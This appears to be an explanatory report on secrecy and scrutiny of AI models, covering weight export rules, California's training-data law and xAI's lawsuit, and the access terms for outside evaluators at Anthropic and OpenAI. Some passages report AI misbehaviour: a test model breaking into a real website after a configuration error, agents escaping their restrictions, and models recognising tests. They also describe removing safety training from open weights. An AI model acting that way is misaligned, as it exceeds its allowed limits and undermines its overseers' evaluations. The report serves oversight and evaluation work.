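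**Export controls** briefly covered weights too. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. On 13 May, two days before developers had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It promised a replacement for the rule, which also covered chips, but introduced no other control on weights. That left the general export rules, which restrict dealings with blacklisted organisations and assistance to foreign weapons programmes. The licence requirement would mainly have affected developers that wanted to run their models in foreign data centres, and would have done little to prevent theft.

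The government can also set conditions as a customer. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to complete a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the framework must include security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to protect weights. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include weight security, but the reported commitments to form safety teams and hire outside auditors don't guarantee that they will.

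### Duties to describe training data

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and the main websites they copied from, but give less detail about licensed data. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027.

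California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that is available to the state's residents, including models released since 2022. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that a developer must post a "high-level summary" covering at least 12 topics. These include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types
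- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or processed them
- when it collected and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

The law exempts some models for security, aviation and defence. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets.

An artist may learn less from such a summary than from a successful membership test. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator might find a dataset's source and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. If the summary names a source, the illustrator at least knows where to look.

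### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a brief summary of its own that it said revealed no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

xAI's first argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals don't use. xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and says it would give competitors a roadmap while giving consumers little information they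 want.

Hattingh examines two versions of this argument. The first is that the law takes the secrets outright, as the state takes land for a road. He knows of no one who has won a trade-secret case with this version, and he doubts that a high-level summary would reveal the secrets. For example, xAI could report that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering method.

In the second version, the law interferes with the property so heavily that the state should pay for it. Courts then weigh the economic damage, the purpose of the law and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. Hattingh thinks California has good answers. Training data can reveal a model's biases and gaps, the state already makes companies disclose other information, such as the chemicals in cleaning products, and companies in a new industry could expect regulation. He also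 grants xAI that disclosure to a regulator might serve part of the public interest, and that a company can't exempt its past models from the law by leaving the market now.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. It can still give specifics as the case continues, and it need not make its secrets public to do so, because courts can seal such evidence.

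The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. xAI says the First Amendment protects it from having to publish statements chosen by the state. Laws that compel speech usually face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling need and restrict speech as little as possible. Commercial speech gets less protection. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably concerns commercial speech because it helps people choose between products. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. According to PPC Land, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, since the evidence did not yet show whether the law went too far. That possibility was not enough for an injunction. He also considered it too early to accept xAI's third argument, that terms such as "dataset" are unconstitutionally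 vague.

California's two main defences are in tension, because more general summaries pose less threat to trade secrets but are also less useful to anyone choosing a model. xAI's position is more consistent than it may seem, since an engineer at a rival company could learn from a technical detail that would mean nothing to most customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, as Hattingh notes, which makes it harder to believe that the required level of detail would ruin a developer.

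xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July Bonta replied that information to help consumers compare models is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute supported the state. In its brief, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued for a relaxed standard for laws that bring out accurate information about products.

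On 18 November xAI again asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so California can still enforce the law.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' fears that the ruling could weaken disclosure laws across the country, even if xAI loses. If the appeals court sides with California only because AB 2013 informs shoppers, the state may find it harder to defend SB 53, which makes developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting unreleased weights. SB 53's exception for trade secrets would help against a Fifth Amendment claim, but not against a compelled-speech claim.

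## Who should be given access to confidential models and data?

Disclosure laws such as California's AB 2013 require developers to tell the public a little about how they build their models. Developers can also show a few outsiders much more, provided those people keep most of it confidential. This doesn't breach confidentiality, because the developer has authorised the access. Each additional person with access could leak the information, but might also notice a danger that the company has missed or would prefer not to disclose.

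The risk added by giving outside evaluators access to a secret depends on how many people already know it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance, an invented figure, of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the yearly chance of a leak from 63.2% to 63.5%. If only ten employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the chance from 1.0% to 1.6%. The example suggests that a company gains little by hiding from evaluators what most of its engineers can read.

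Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models. In May they tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. Tests can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI described an outside evaluation in which a configuration error gave its models access to the internet, and one of them broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target.

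### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has given six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

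OpenAI's agreements with four organisations cover narrower projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common rules, including secure on-site workspaces and cool-off periods for evaluators with conflicts of interest. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the other three organisations' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

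| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Who may redact | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's risk teams do | Anthropic, within categories set in advance | Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI may ask for a delay; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
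| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | The same | OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests | The same | OpenAI may ask for a delay; nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The same | OpenAI may ask for a delay; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

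The categories of information Anthropic can redact include customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic decides whether something falls within a category (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), so it could redact more by interpreting the categories broadly.

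OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet that pledge, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce has access for six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved and any request to see more. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

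The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most restrictive of these terms. The public knows least about those models, and a company may use one for months before releasing anything similar. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is separate from OpenAI's management, but nobody outside the organisation will read the complete findings.

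Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that developers feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, an understandable worry given that METR works at both companies. The developers discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems better, because an engineer may be less willing to describe a safety failure with another employee listening, whereas separate teams would only require the evaluator to have some extra staff.

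### What METR found and could not publish

METR had already studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, working from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company added that it might plausibly have passed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could explain this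 judgement better because it had read both versions.

The public then had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a wider right than the one it announced in October.

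Redaction removed much less from an earlier METR project, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because describing how a company's agents misbehave doesn't help competitors much, while evidence of what speeds up its research is what they want.

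### Grades of access

Evaluators can learn more as a developer lets them further into a model, and the developer has more to lose:

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Harmful answers, skills, weak refusals | Answers it already sells |
| Extra outputs, such as probabilities and raw reasoning | Signs that the model recognised a test; hints that a text was in its training data | Material for distillation; perhaps the last layer |
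| Fine-tuning | Whether a missing ability is absent or only hidden | Memorised text and abilities that safety training had suppressed |
| Full weights | How the model reaches an answer, and how it behaves when someone alters its internal calculations | The whole model, if the evaluator holds a copy |

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison. With the API, an evaluator can try different wordings. The raw reasoning might show that the model can produce a method, or that it refused because it detected a possible test. Fine-tuning the model on a few compliant answers could show whether the refusal was the only thing preventing it from giving instructions. Someone with the weights could look for the internal signals that appear when the model detects a possible test, suppress them and ask again.

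Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in a talk, reported by EconoTimes, that full weights also let others repeat an experiment after the developer has withdrawn the model. She added that an evaluator who tests only the model can misjudge an agent, because a weaker model with better software around it may outperform a stronger one.

Which version of a model testers can access matters as much as how deep their access is. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

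Evaluators need logs, documents and conversations with staff to learn whether a company's monitors cover every agent and whether anyone acts on the monitors' warnings. They can't learn this from the model's weights, even if they have all of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) relied partly on this kind of non-weight access. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, none of which required sharing weights.

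### Inspecting without taking a copy

An evaluator can study weights or data without taking them away. In September 2024, for example, authors suing OpenAI agreed to inspect its training data in a secure room at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. In a related case, OpenAI gave newspapers' lawyers virtual machines to search for the papers' articles.

In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased their work on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure or many of the file names, which showed where the articles had been used. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the work deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the lawyers had requested. The arrangement that kept the training data under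 OpenAI's control also left the lawyers' evidence under its control. An inspector needs a way to save notes and results that the company can check for secrets but cannot delete.

With supervised remote access, the evaluator sends a program to the company, which runs it on the model and checks the results before returning them. The evaluator can measure the model's internal signals without receiving any weights, but the company must make sure the results don't contain hidden weights. The company also sees the test. If the test contains secret questions about biological weapons, a government may not want to share them. A company that knows the questions could also train its model to pass.

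A trusted execution environment can let an evaluator test a developer's model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. Both sides approve the program, the protected hardware runs it, and only an agreed result, such as a score, comes out. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, using a small public model and harmless questions. The trial showed that the procedure works, but a leading model would need many more chips. A fixed test is also a poor fit for investigators, who usually need to ask new questions after a surprising answer.

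### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make them confidential again, but it may still keep its training data and methods secret, as many open-weight developers do.

Researchers benefit most obviously from access to model weights. Carlini and colleagues could check their estimates of a model's width against open-weight models whose width they knew, and most experiments on compressing stolen weights or extracting training text also depend on open-weight models. An outsider who wants to study a closed model's internals needs permission from the company, which the findings might embarrass.

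Open weights also increase competition. A firm such as Fireworks can run a model it did not pay to train, and customers can move to another supplier without changing models. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so its patients' questions never reach the developer and nobody abroad can switch the service off. But the hospital then has to secure those computers itself, which it may do worse than a large developer would.

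But a developer can't take back a model after publishing its weights. Meta's takedown requests did little to stop LLaMA from spreading, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publication will find it just as hard to contain the model. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

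Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training the model to withhold it. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The model stayed poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens about it, but it could still use such information when someone included it in a prompt. Filtering would be much harder for a skill such as hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming.

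Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Supporters of open release ask how much harm it adds to what people can already do with a search engine or an existing open model. By that standard, publishing a model slightly better than the best open one adds little. But each release becomes the comparison for the next, so a series of small steps can make a dangerous ability available to everyone even though no single release looked reckless.

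DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If a developer keeps a model closed for a year, open models may therefore match its abilities before the year is over, but the delay gives defenders some time to fix software flaws that the model can find. Delay is the better choice for a model with a new dangerous ability, because the developer can still publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. The argument for secrecy is much weaker once several open models can do the same things.

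### Secrecy and scrutiny

Critics suspect that companies call information confidential because it is embarrassing. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that what a company considers valuable can overlap with the evidence of a model's risk, which makes the suspicion hard to test.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their conclusions. Cotra, who works with METR, says competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is difficult. Outside scientists stand to gain less from fast development than employees do, so they may weigh the risks differently. Published evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators. Without it, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and nobody would know.

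Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR's finding about the early-warning threshold suggests that it will disagree with Anthropic in public, but a company that dislikes such findings can still end the arrangement.

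Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions. According to Brinsa, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to speed up development. If faster development is dangerous, publishing those details could increase the risk. Disclosure can also help thieves, for example by showing which server holds the weights or which alarms don't work.

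This defence is good for training methods and security details, but much weaker for facts such as how many agents escaped their restrictions or how long staff took to notice, because no rival can use those numbers to train a better model. A company could also agree to release the redacted evidence once its methods are out of date. Readers could then check whether the evaluators had judged well, though too late to affect the original decision.

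### Government evaluators

Governments already test some models by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with American and British government bodies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

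A law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw, which would answer Gyges' main objection. It could also deter leaks, since American federal employees already face prison for unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets they learn at work.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners can order changes, which METR can't, but they normally keep their findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors that depositors couldn't read. A law that gave government evaluators a bank examiner's powers would also need to require them to publish, or the public might learn less than it does from METR, which can publish its findings.

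Governments also have their own interests. An agency that checks a model for hacking skills may belong to a government that wants to use those skills, and officials may hesitate to criticise a company that supplies the armed forces. A single office that holds several developers' secrets would also be a valuable target for spies. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Leaving the weights and most of the evidence on each company's own machines would limit what a theft from a central office could expose.
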